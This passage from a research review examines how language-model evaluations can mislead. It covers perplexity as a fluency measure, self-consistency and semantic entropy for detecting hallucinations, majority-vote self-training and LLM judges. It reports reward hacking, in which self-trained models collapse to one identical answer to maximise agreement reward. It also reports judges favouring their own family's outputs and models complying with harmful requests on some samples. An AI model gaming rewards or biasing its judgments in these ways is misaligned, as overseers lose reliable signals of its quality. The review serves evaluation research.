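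Short samples add further errors. Cutting a text after 20 tokens can leave a fragment of a harmless word that resembles a swear word. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective's scores tended to match human judgments better when the continuations were longer. Five years later, the TIDE experiments still used 20 tokens. Toxicity in this sense also covers only rude or abusive language, so any of these classifiers would give a low rating to polite instructions for poisoning someone.

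### Human ratings that contradict perplexity

One widely used method combines three language models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, trained one helper model on harmless online comments and another on toxic ones, then used both to adjust the original model's choice of each token:

$$\tilde{P}(x_t)\propto P(x_t)\left(\frac{P^{+}(x_t)}{P^{-}(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$P$ comes from the original model, $P^{+}$ from the harmless helper and $P^{-}$ from the toxic helper, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment lowers the probability of tokens that are much more common in toxic comments.

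Liu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 Large and scored its fluency with the larger GPT-2 XL. Detoxification raised perplexity from 25.45 to 32.41, which suggests a clear loss of quality, but crowd workers rated the detoxified text just as fluent as the original model's and less toxic. The workers compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts, with three workers judging each pair.

The contrast was sharper when Liu and colleagues used the same technique to control sentiment. GPT-2 XL gave the positively steered outputs a perplexity of 45.83, compared with 29.28 for unmodified GPT-2. Yet people rated the steered text as more fluent than GPT-2's when the task was to give a negative opening a positive ending. They also preferred it to the output of a GPT-2 model trained further on positive text, even though that output had a perplexity of only 30.52.

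A likely explanation is that the most predictable ending to a gloomy opening is a gloomy one, so a cheerful ending gets a higher perplexity however well the model writes it. The same applies to harmless replies to toxic prompts. Detoxification is supposed to change what the model usually writes, and a scorer from the same family penalises departures from what that family usually writes. TIDE's tests fit this account. When Saglam and Kalogerias limited how far the embeddings could move from the original prompt, perplexity fell and toxicity rose. A related scorer can therefore score a modified output too harshly as well as too leniently.

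Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, found another large disagreement between perplexity and human ratings. Their method, ADLM, adds a layer to GPT-2 that helps it separate toxic from harmless text. On toxic prompts, ADLM's output had a perplexity of 159.66, against 95.58 for DExperts and 59.13 for unmodified GPT-2. But the 45 people in their study rated ADLM's text as more fluent and more grammatical than DExperts' text, and found no reliable difference in coherence.

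Kwak and colleagues argue that some increase in perplexity is unavoidable when a model continues a toxic prompt harmlessly. They also attribute most of the increase to incoherent text written to avoid toxicity. That second explanation is hard to reconcile with their own raters' judgments, which did not show ADLM to be less coherent than competing methods.

Perplexity can also make a method look better than it is, especially if the method uses perplexity to choose its outputs. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) uses perplexity both to select outputs and to evaluate them. Its system adjusts some of GPT-2's parameters as it generates text, then checks the perplexity of the finished text. If the perplexity exceeds a threshold, the system generates the text again with a lighter adjustment. If no attempt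 passes, it keeps the one with the lowest perplexity.

With a threshold of 30, the average perplexity was 22.64, lower than the 25.45 of unmodified GPT-2. Yang and colleagues describe their method as the first to improve fluency and reduce toxicity at the same time. However, human raters gave its fluency 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for GPT-2. The difference is small and may be noise, but it does not support the claim that fluency improved. Yang and colleagues suggest that the toxicity classifier may have pushed the model towards more natural text. Selection is a simpler explanation for the lower perplexity, since perplexity was significantly higher without the rewriting step. Scores from the translation metric COMET similarly overstated the quality of translations chosen partly by their COMET scores.

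### Repetition, short texts and steering

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested perplexity by damaging good writing. They used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles of verified quality. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times cut the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8 and lowered it for every passage. Perplexity falls because each repetition is easier to predict than the one before. Perplexity did better with an isolated error, rising in 70% of passages when the researchers repeated only the final token, once.

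Perplexity also depends on a passage's length and final punctuation. Many passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, although they came from the same carefully edited articles. Two sentences scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined. In a slightly different sample, deleting the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169 to 280. Detoxification studies often score continuations of only 20 tokens. The prompt gives the scorer some context, which probably reduces the effect, but a method that shortens replies or ends them differently could still change their perplexity without changing their quality.

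These weaknesses become serious when a method tends to produce loops, as some forms of steering do. *Activation steering* pushes a model towards or away from some kind of content by changing the numbers inside it as it writes. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares three steering methods with two simpler approaches: adding an instruction to the prompt and training the model further on examples. In the main experiment, each approach had to bring a given topic, such as carrots, into the replies to general prompts like "Tell a story". The experiment used 60 topics, with 1,000 replies for each combination of topic, model and method.

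Qwen and SmolLM models generated the replies. OLMo2-13B, a model from a different developer, computed each reply's perplexity, and a larger OLMo model graded its fluency from 0 to 2. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and graded fluency was zero.

Macocco and colleagues found two opposite errors behind this result. Steered models often fell into loops such as "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which had low perplexity. Models with further training sometimes wrote fluent, original, slightly literary sentences that had high perplexity, including a description of a sound "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Using an unrelated scorer did not help with either error. It can remove the advantage that models related to the scorer get, but any good language model will give a loop low perplexity.

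The result depends on how accurate the judge's fluency grades were. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 replies themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Their fluency grades matched the judge's exactly in 1,004 of 1,188 usable cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.62 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). At that level, the judge's errors are unlikely to explain a correlation of zero, though a study with only human grades would be more direct.

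The steering methods that succeeded in adding the topic also made the text much less fluent and less responsive to the prompt. Macocco and colleagues attribute part of this decline to repetition and cite three other studies from 2026 that also observed repetition. They also confirm Wu and colleagues' 2025 finding that a simple instruction or further training beat several steering methods at adding a topic.

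It is unclear how far the correlation applies to detoxification, because the fluency results come from the experiments that added topics. When the task was to remove toxic language, steering worked better than either simpler approach. Steering towards a topic had little effect on models trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the chatbots people use, and their text stayed fluent. A perplexity check on such a model might look reassuring simply because the steering barely worked.

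### Where perplexity and people agree

Perplexity does detect some serious failures. Besides detoxifying GPT-2, Yang and colleagues tried to reduce its gender bias. They tested an existing method, A-INLP, which removes information about gender from the model's predictions. It raised perplexity from 11.35 to 18.40, and human ratings of fluency fell from 4.03 to 2.03 out of 5. Yang and colleagues' own method had a perplexity of 12.66 and a rating of 3.82, so the three systems rank in the same order by perplexity and by human rating.

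*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the *attention heads* most responsible for toxic language and shifts their output while the model generates text. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one token to another. The original, unmodified model then computes the perplexity of the result. The paper treats low perplexity as a sign that the change has not disrupted the model's probability distribution, which is a narrower and more defensible claim than saying the text is fluent.

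The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a model from another developer, grade fluency on a three-point scale. They tried 24 settings across four models, varying the number of heads and the strength of the shift. In all four models, the setting with the highest perplexity also had the lowest fluency grade. The clearest case was a Mistral-7B setting that cut the toxicity score to 0.05, far below any other setting for that model. Its perplexity was 71.76, compared with about 10 for the others, and its fluency grade was 0.30, compared with at least 1.70. This setting would have looked best on toxicity alone, but its high perplexity correctly indicated that the model's output had collapsed.

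Smaller differences in perplexity were harder to interpret. On one dataset, Mistral-7B had nearly the same perplexity with *CausalDetox* (10.83) as with an older steering method (10.92), but GPT-4o-mini graded the fluency of their outputs 1.49 and 1.04, respectively. Two people also rated 60 outputs from Llama-3-8B without knowing which method had produced them. For fluency, they gave *CausalDetox* 1.79 out of 2, only slightly different from the unmodified model's 1.89 and the older method's 1.75. Their ratings also confirmed a modest reduction in toxicity.

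Perplexity probably works best for comparing different strengths of one method. The method's purpose stays the same across settings, so a sudden jump in perplexity is likely to mean damage. Different methods produce different content and styles, which also affect perplexity. A fixed limit across methods could therefore go badly wrong, as two earlier results show. A-INLP raised perplexity by 62% and halved the fluency rating. DExperts, when steering towards positive sentiment, raised it by 57% but got better fluency ratings than the original model. The comparison is rough because the prompts and tasks differed, but a limit strict enough to reject A-INLP would probably come close to rejecting DExperts.

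Agreement also depends on how a method fails. Steering that produces unlikely combinations of words raises perplexity, while steering that makes the model repeat itself lowers it. A developer who doesn't know which failure to expect needs a measure besides perplexity.

### Unequal effects on dialects and social groups

An average over all outputs can hide harm to particular groups of people. Welbl and colleagues found that detoxification made their model worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. This is partly because of the toxicity classifiers, which earlier studies had found tend to rate African-American English as more toxic than other English and often misjudge harmless sentences containing words such as "gay". Training or filtering with these ratings therefore removes harmless text along with the abuse.

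Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021, and Welbl and colleagues describe their own results as consistent with it. Both teams used likelihood as it was traditionally used, to compare models on the same human writing. A developer can run this test separately for each dialect or subject to see where the modified model has become worse. But Welbl and colleagues warn that a model can do well on such measures and still make social bias worse.

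Yang and colleagues found a related effect in generated text. They took 175 prompts that mentioned a man or a woman, made a second version of each with the gender reversed, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. The gap between the two groups was 5.50 for unmodified GPT-2, 6.26 for DExperts, 10.46 for PPLM (an older steering method) and 2.84 for Yang and colleagues' own detoxification method. A single average for each method would have hidden these gaps, though they are harder to interpret than gaps on human writing because the models may have written about different things for men and women.

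Related scorers could make this problem worse. If a whole family of models has learned little about a dialect, its members will assign high perplexity to fluent sentences in that dialect. A detoxified model that stopped writing in the dialect would then get a better fluency score.

### Measures that do not depend on likelihood

The best easily computed substitute for perplexity in the experiments by Macocco and colleagues was the *type-token ratio*, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Text that repeats itself in a loop has a very low ratio. Across the same 48 combinations of model and method, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with graded fluency, whereas perplexity had no correlation. Liu and colleagues and Kwak and colleagues used a related measure that counts distinct sequences of one, two or three words.

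These counts detect little besides repetition. A random list of different words would get a perfect type-token ratio. Macocco and colleagues themselves doubt that the ratio would still be useful for better steering methods, whose damage may be subtler than repetition. Using the ratio and perplexity together makes more sense than using either alone, because random words raise perplexity and repetition lowers the ratio.

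Judges from another developer can assess more than repetition, but their reliability varies with the question. In the same study, the judge agreed well with people on whether a reply was toxic (weighted kappa 0.86) but much less well on whether it followed the prompt (0.46). In 176 cases the judge gave full marks where a person gave half. Many of these were replies to prompts such as "Explain a belief" that defined the word instead of explaining a particular belief. Because of its safety training, the judge also often returned no grade when Macocco and colleagues asked whether replies to toxic prompts had followed the instructions, so a safety study can lose data on the outputs it most needs to examine.

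Human ratings are the most direct evidence of how a text reads, but the studies here are small, and in nearly all of them the raters worked for the people who invented the method. Rating random samples is also inefficient when serious failures are rare, because raters spend most of their time on harmless text. Welbl and colleagues therefore gave annotators extra outputs with high automatic toxicity scores, then weighted the results to correct for the imbalance. This can still miss harmful outputs that the classifier rates as safe, so raters also need to see some outputs with low scores. Researchers can also use a set of human ratings to statistically correct a larger set of automatic scores.

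## Repeated sampling and answers that are consistently wrong

Predictable text scores well on perplexity whether or not it is true, so many systems that answer factual questions rely instead on self-consistency, the agreement among repeated answers. The reasoning is that a model without the relevant knowledge has to guess, and its guesses will vary. Repeated sampling catches many guesses, but it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

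### From agreement to a confidence score

In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so a program cannot just count identical answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead sample ten answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

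The method sorts the answers by having a second language model decide whether one answer implies another, given the question. It groups two answers together only if each implies the other, which can be too strict. Asked when a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method counted two meanings and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

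The spread across groups is the *semantic entropy*:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the model's answer has meaning $c$. Farquhar and colleagues estimate this probability from the token probabilities of the answers in each group. If a developer keeps the token probabilities private, the share of samples in each group works about as well.

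Semantic entropy measures how a model's answers divide among different meanings, without using the correct answer. Suppose a model gives 16 answers. If all 16 mean the same thing, whether right or wrong, one group has probability 1, and the semantic entropy is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is −0.5 log 0.5 − 0.5 log 0.5, or 0.69. It is 0.23 if 15 answers share a meaning and one differs, and 2.77 if all 16 have different meanings.

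Researchers usually evaluate such scores by their *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 for guessing). Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it doesn't address errors that a model repeats because it learned a common misconception. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* nonetheless describes semantic entropy as readily usable as "a safety gate" in clinical work. The article also recommends other safeguards, such as drawing answers from approved sources. A hospital would need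 them, because a gate based on agreement alone would pass every medical misconception that the model states consistently.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their numerical representations instead of testing whether they imply each other. Better grouping doesn't solve the problem of consistently wrong answers, because even a perfect method will give zero entropy when every answer has the same wrong meaning.

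### Errors that every sample repeats

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had already described this problem in *SAC3*. The number 3691 is prime, but in one of their examples a model said three times that it is not. The model claimed twice that 7 and 13 divide the number, and once that 7 and 19 do. The opposite failure also occurred when ChatGPT answered a question about US senators correctly, then gave several wrong answers when sampled at a higher temperature. Zhang and colleagues concluded that self-consistency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for establishing that a statement is true.

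Their method, SAC3, adds two checks: it rewords the question, and it asks a second model both versions. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the first model correctly said yes, contradicting its earlier answer that 3691 is not prime. On two sets of open-ended questions, SAC3 reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77, improvements of about 0.14 and 0.07 over self-consistency. It scored up to 0.994 on yes-or-no questions, but one of those sets was too easy. Every number in it was prime and every planted wrong answer said the number was not, so a checker that called all numbers prime would have had a perfect score.

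In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined the problem precisely and measured how common it is. They took a model's answer at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. A wrong first answer is a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples mean the same thing as it does, and an inconsistent error otherwise. Llama 3.1 70B marked answers as right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers, and a manual check of 300 of its decisions found one mistake.

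Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models, five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

Agreement between samples becomes a weaker filter as models improve if consistent errors decrease more slowly than inconsistent ones. Suppose a small model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, 50 of them consistently. Rejecting every answer on which the samples disagree removes 150 errors, or three quarters. If a larger model gets only 100 wrong but still gets 50 wrong consistently, the same rule removes only half of its errors.

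Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause, but suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possibility. Larger models' answers may also vary less in general, which would turn some inconsistent errors into consistent ones. The count of consistent errors depends on the temperature too, since more random sampling would produce more varied answers. All nine models date from 2024 and answered short factual questions, so the trend may not hold for models that reason at length or look things up.

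Tan and colleagues then tested how well four kinds of detector separated each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

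Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors. Across four models and both sets of questions, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because Tan and colleagues picked errors on which the samples agreed, and if every wrong answer has zero entropy, no correct answer can look more certain. The results for the other detectors are more informative because those detectors don't count samples. All of them still did worse on self-consistent errors, so the model's token probabilities, stated opinion and internal states also make these errors look more like correct answers.

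Drawing more samples doesn't help either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse questions with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the chance that one sample is right and $m$ the number of samples. Then

$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong})\le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}\ \text{ if }\rho>\tfrac12,\qquad \Pr(\text{majority wrong})\ge 1-e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}\ \text{ if }\rho<\tfrac12$$

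If a model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 15 samples is right about 79% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples about 98%. If it is right 40% of the time, those figures are 21% and 2%. More samples make the vote a more accurate measure of which answer the model tends to give. Wang and colleagues note that the two cases generally can't be told apart without outside information, because a clear majority looks equally reliable in both.

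### Adding a second model's internal states

The most successful detector in these tests was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a question and answer. People or a program first have to label some answers as right or wrong, and the probe learns which internal patterns go with errors. Tan and colleagues extended this by giving the same question and answer to a second model, the *verifier*, and training another probe on its internal states. The final error score is a weighted average:

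$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,s^{\mathcal M}+\lambda\,s^{\mathcal V}$$

Here $s^{\mathcal M}$ comes from the probe on the model that wrote the answer and $s^{\mathcal V}$ from the probe on the verifier. The researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ that worked best on separate labelled data.

The verifier improved detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When the probes were trained on TriviaQA questions instead, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The second test is closer to real use, where the questions seldom match the training set.

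The method relies on different models making different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure is from a single pair of models, one much larger than the other, so it is weak evidence of how often models in general share errors.

A further test suggests that the verifier's size mattered more than its family. Tan and colleagues tried four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors.

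| Verifier | Family | AUROC with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Different | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Different | 0.879 |

Switching to a verifier from another model family added about 0.01 at either size, while switching from a small verifier to a large one added about 0.03. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weight was 1, which leaves out the original model's states. A larger model from the same family can apparently detect many errors that a small model cannot, at least on factual questions where larger models have more knowledge. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from one test on one set of questions.

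Probes also require labelled answers and a model's internal states, which companies selling access to closed models usually don't expose. Even an AUROC of 0.87 means the detector ranks a wrong answer as safer than a right one in about one of every eight such pairs.

### Agreement after safety training

Training a model to be safer or more helpful can increase agreement among its sampled answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, compared two versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The base version's ten answers all fell into one group on 1.0% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions and human preferences. On questions where all ten answers fell into one group, no method that relies on variation among samples can separate right answers from wrong ones.

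The effect was much smaller in other families, at 5.5% for a Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model, so it seems to depend on how developers train the model. The rates also depend on how the answers are grouped. Liu's main method compared overlapping pairs of characters, which could group "it is safe" with "it is not safe". Across all 790 questions, this method put all the answers to a question in one group 40% of the time, while grouping by numerical representations of meaning did so 79% of the time. The comparison between the two Qwen versions is more trustworthy than either rate, because Liu grouped both versions' answers in the same way. More agreement after safety training doesn't show that the answers have become more accurate.

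A model may refuse a harmful request in one sample and comply at least partly in another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge from another developer, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. When the temperature was fixed, the average share was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Just over half of the unstable requests only moved between refusal and partial compliance. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, and those about self-harm the most stable.

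For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies in 92.5% of cases. Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, and more at high temperatures. That gives a better estimate of the model's usual behaviour, but a safety evaluation also needs to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 5% of the time. Ten samples will all be refusals in 60% of tests, and a majority vote will almost never reveal the problem. But if 100 people send the request, the chance that at least one gets a harmful answer is over 99%. The rate of harmful replies, with a margin of error, is therefore more useful than the majority label. High consistency can also mislead, since a model that complies with a dangerous request every time is perfectly consistent.

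The labels also depended on the judge. When Llama 3.1 70B relabelled the replies of two of the models, it agreed with Claude on 89.1% of about 35,000 replies, with a kappa of 0.62. Llama labelled 2,520 replies as refusals that Claude had labelled as partial or full compliance, while the reverse happened only 203 times. No people labelled the replies, so it is unclear which judge was right. When Larsen counted only replies on which both judges agreed, 17.5% of requests still received more than one label, down from 26.8%.

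Claude also sometimes gave different labels to identical texts, in 0.44% of pairs of identical replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen2.5-7B. Claude ran at its default temperature, which probably contributed. Repeating the judgment would average out this noise, but not any consistent leniency or strictness. The gap between the judges was far larger than this inconsistency, so a judge can be quite repeatable and still differ systematically from another.

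### Training a model on its own majority vote

Agreement is even less trustworthy when a model is trained to produce it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Solutions that reached the most common answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. Training then made the rewarded solutions more likely, and the process was repeated with new problems. The training never used the correct answers.

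At first this worked well. On two of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on new problems was about the same as when it was trained on the correct answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy rose for roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, so a developer who watched only the agreement among samples would have seen the best results at that point.

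After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clear example from a smaller Qwen model. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both answers earned full reward because every sample ended in 0.

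The problem can start well before such a collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the likeliest answer to a question drives that answer's probability towards 1, even if it is wrong. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster when Qwen2.5-7B trained on majority votes than when it trained on correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. The same mechanism affects safety. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that majority-vote training on harmful requests tends to strengthen whichever response already dominates, refusal or compliance.

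Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the method works despite wrong votes because each training step combines many problems, so a wrong vote on one hardly matters. The effect of the errors depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. To test this, they scored a model's solutions against the correct answers, flipped some of the rewards, and measured the cosine between the resulting training step and the original, which is 1 when both steps point the same way.

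| Change to the correct rewards | Cosine with the correct step |
|---|---|
| 20% flipped at random | 1.01 |
| 20% flipped according to the length of the solution | 0.29 |
| 31% flipped according to the length of the solution | −0.13 |
| Replaced by majority vote | 1.00 |

(The value above 1 is sampling error.) Random mistakes cancelled out, but the same number of mistakes with a common pattern misdirected the training. Errors in the majority votes behaved like random mistakes in all five models that Wilson and colleagues tested. Shared errors also do more damage than scattered ones in a circular check. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where a model has the same misconception about many questions. Consistently failing to recognize some kind of harm would be an error of this sort, though they tested only mathematics.

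Even without a collapse, training on majority votes did not work as well as training on correct answers. After 20 training steps, Wilson and colleagues took 64 samples per problem on a standard mathematics test and scored the most common answer. Training on votes raised the accuracy of that answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. The accuracy of single answers rose by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with correct answers, so training on votes had mostly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first try.

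Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One is to stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point. Two others are to use fixed votes from the original model and to train only on the easiest third of the problems. These two can work without known answers, but neither can correct a majority that was wrong from the start. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, says that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness" and that later safeguards still depend on the model's own answers.

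### When agreement is useful evidence

Disagreement among the sampled answers is more informative than agreement. If a model gives several incompatible answers to a factual question, most of them must be wrong, so a system can decline to answer, look it up or pass the question to a person. Farquhar and colleagues showed that declining the most uncertain questions raised accuracy on the rest. They also argue that arbitrary errors made up a large share of the mistakes in the models they studied, because semantic entropy outperformed a detector that could in principle also find other kinds of error.

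Agreement is also useful for sorting problems by difficulty. Shafayat and colleagues chose the easiest third of DAPO in two ways: by how often the model was right and by how often its samples agreed. Both selections delayed the collapse and let the model keep improving, even though the second could be made without knowing the correct answers.

Before using agreement to approve answers, a developer needs to know how often unanimous answers are wrong for this model and this kind of question, and training must not have rewarded agreement since that rate was measured. If experts check 200 unanimous answers about drug doses and find 12 errors, the developer learns that roughly 6% of such answers are wrong. Semantic entropy could not have identified those 12, because it would have been zero for all 200 answers.

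## Experiments with judges from several model families

A judge could catch a mistake that a model repeats in every sample, but its verdict may depend on who wrote the answer. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles and then judged the summaries without being told who wrote them. The models favoured their own summaries. People also preferred GPT-4's summaries, choosing them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred them much more strongly.

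Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify summaries each model had written itself, self-preference increased as recognition improved.

### Judges and predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation, that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other. This gap was the largest among the eight judges tested, though favouritism may not explain all of it. GPT-4 won most of its comparisons, and the few it lost may have been close calls on which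 any judge would often disagree with voters.

Some of the disagreements were about style. One user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave only a list, while GPT-4 first explained that as a language model it could not see physical objects. Voters preferred the list, but GPT-4 preferred its own reply.

Wataoka and colleagues tested the role of predictability by grouping pairs of replies by the difference in their perplexity under the judge, then comparing the judge's choices with the voters' choices in each group. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than the voters did. For these four, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the replies. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so a judge that favours predictable text in general would appear to favour its own.

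If that is right, a judge's verdict partly reflects the perplexity it assigns to a reply. But the test left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because their perplexities were unavailable, so the explanation is untested on the judge with the strongest bias. Predictability alone also does not explain why one of the four judges that fit the pattern, a Pythia model from the OpenAssistant project, slightly *underrated* its own replies even though it assigned them lower perplexity than other models' replies.

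### Separating bias from quality

A judge might also favour answers from other models in its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 open-ended English prompts, giving six pairs per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, for 9,312 judgments in total. According to the paper, no judge graded its own text.

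An answer that wins in both orders gets one point, and if the winner changes with the order, each answer gets half a point. A judge's *support* for a family is the average number of points it gives that family's answers. Because the points for each pair add up to 1, each judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' answers an average of 0.460. This difference of 0.160 may overstate the judge's favouritism, because Qwen's answers may have been better, and a fair judge would then also have given them more support. Comparing judges on the same answers helps separate favouritism from answer quality. The other three judges also rated Qwen's answers well, giving them an average of 0.544, so only the 0.076 between their average and the Qwen judge's score is specific to the Qwen judge.

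| Family | Support from its own judge | Same judge's average support for other families | Difference | Other judges' average support for this family | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The last difference for Llama reflects rounding. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers as much extra support as the Qwen judge gave Qwen's. Comparing one judge's support across families makes the Yi judge look perfectly fair, because Yi's answers were the weakest of the four.

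The algebra shows why. Awuni and colleagues divide the support that judge $j$ gives family $c$ into parts, which in this balanced design reduce to

$$P(j,c)=\tfrac12+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is how far the four judges' average support for the family lies above or below one half, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. The extra support adds up to zero across the judges of any one family, and across the families graded by any one judge. For a family $f$ and its own judge, the two differences in the table are then

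$$P(f,f)-\tfrac13\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c)=\tfrac43\,(b_f+\gamma_{ff}),\qquad P(f,f)-\tfrac13\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)=\tfrac43\,\gamma_{ff}$$

The family's general strength, $b_f$, cancels out only when different judges evaluate the same answers. Across the four families, the misleading measure correlated at 0.95 with estimated strength.

Averaged over the four families, a related judge gave 6.7 percentage points more support than unrelated judges did, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4 points. About a quarter of this difference comes from the choice of baseline, because each unrelated judge gives more support to its own family and therefore less to the others. Measured against the average of all four judges, the Qwen judge's extra support for Qwen is 5.7 points, and the average effect across families is about 5 points.

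Holding the answers fixed controls for differences in quality that all the judges detect, but not for merits that only a related judge detects. A Qwen judge may assess Qwen's answers most accurately. For similar reasons, other researchers dispute how much of the measured favouritism is unjustified.

### Comparing the verdicts with people's

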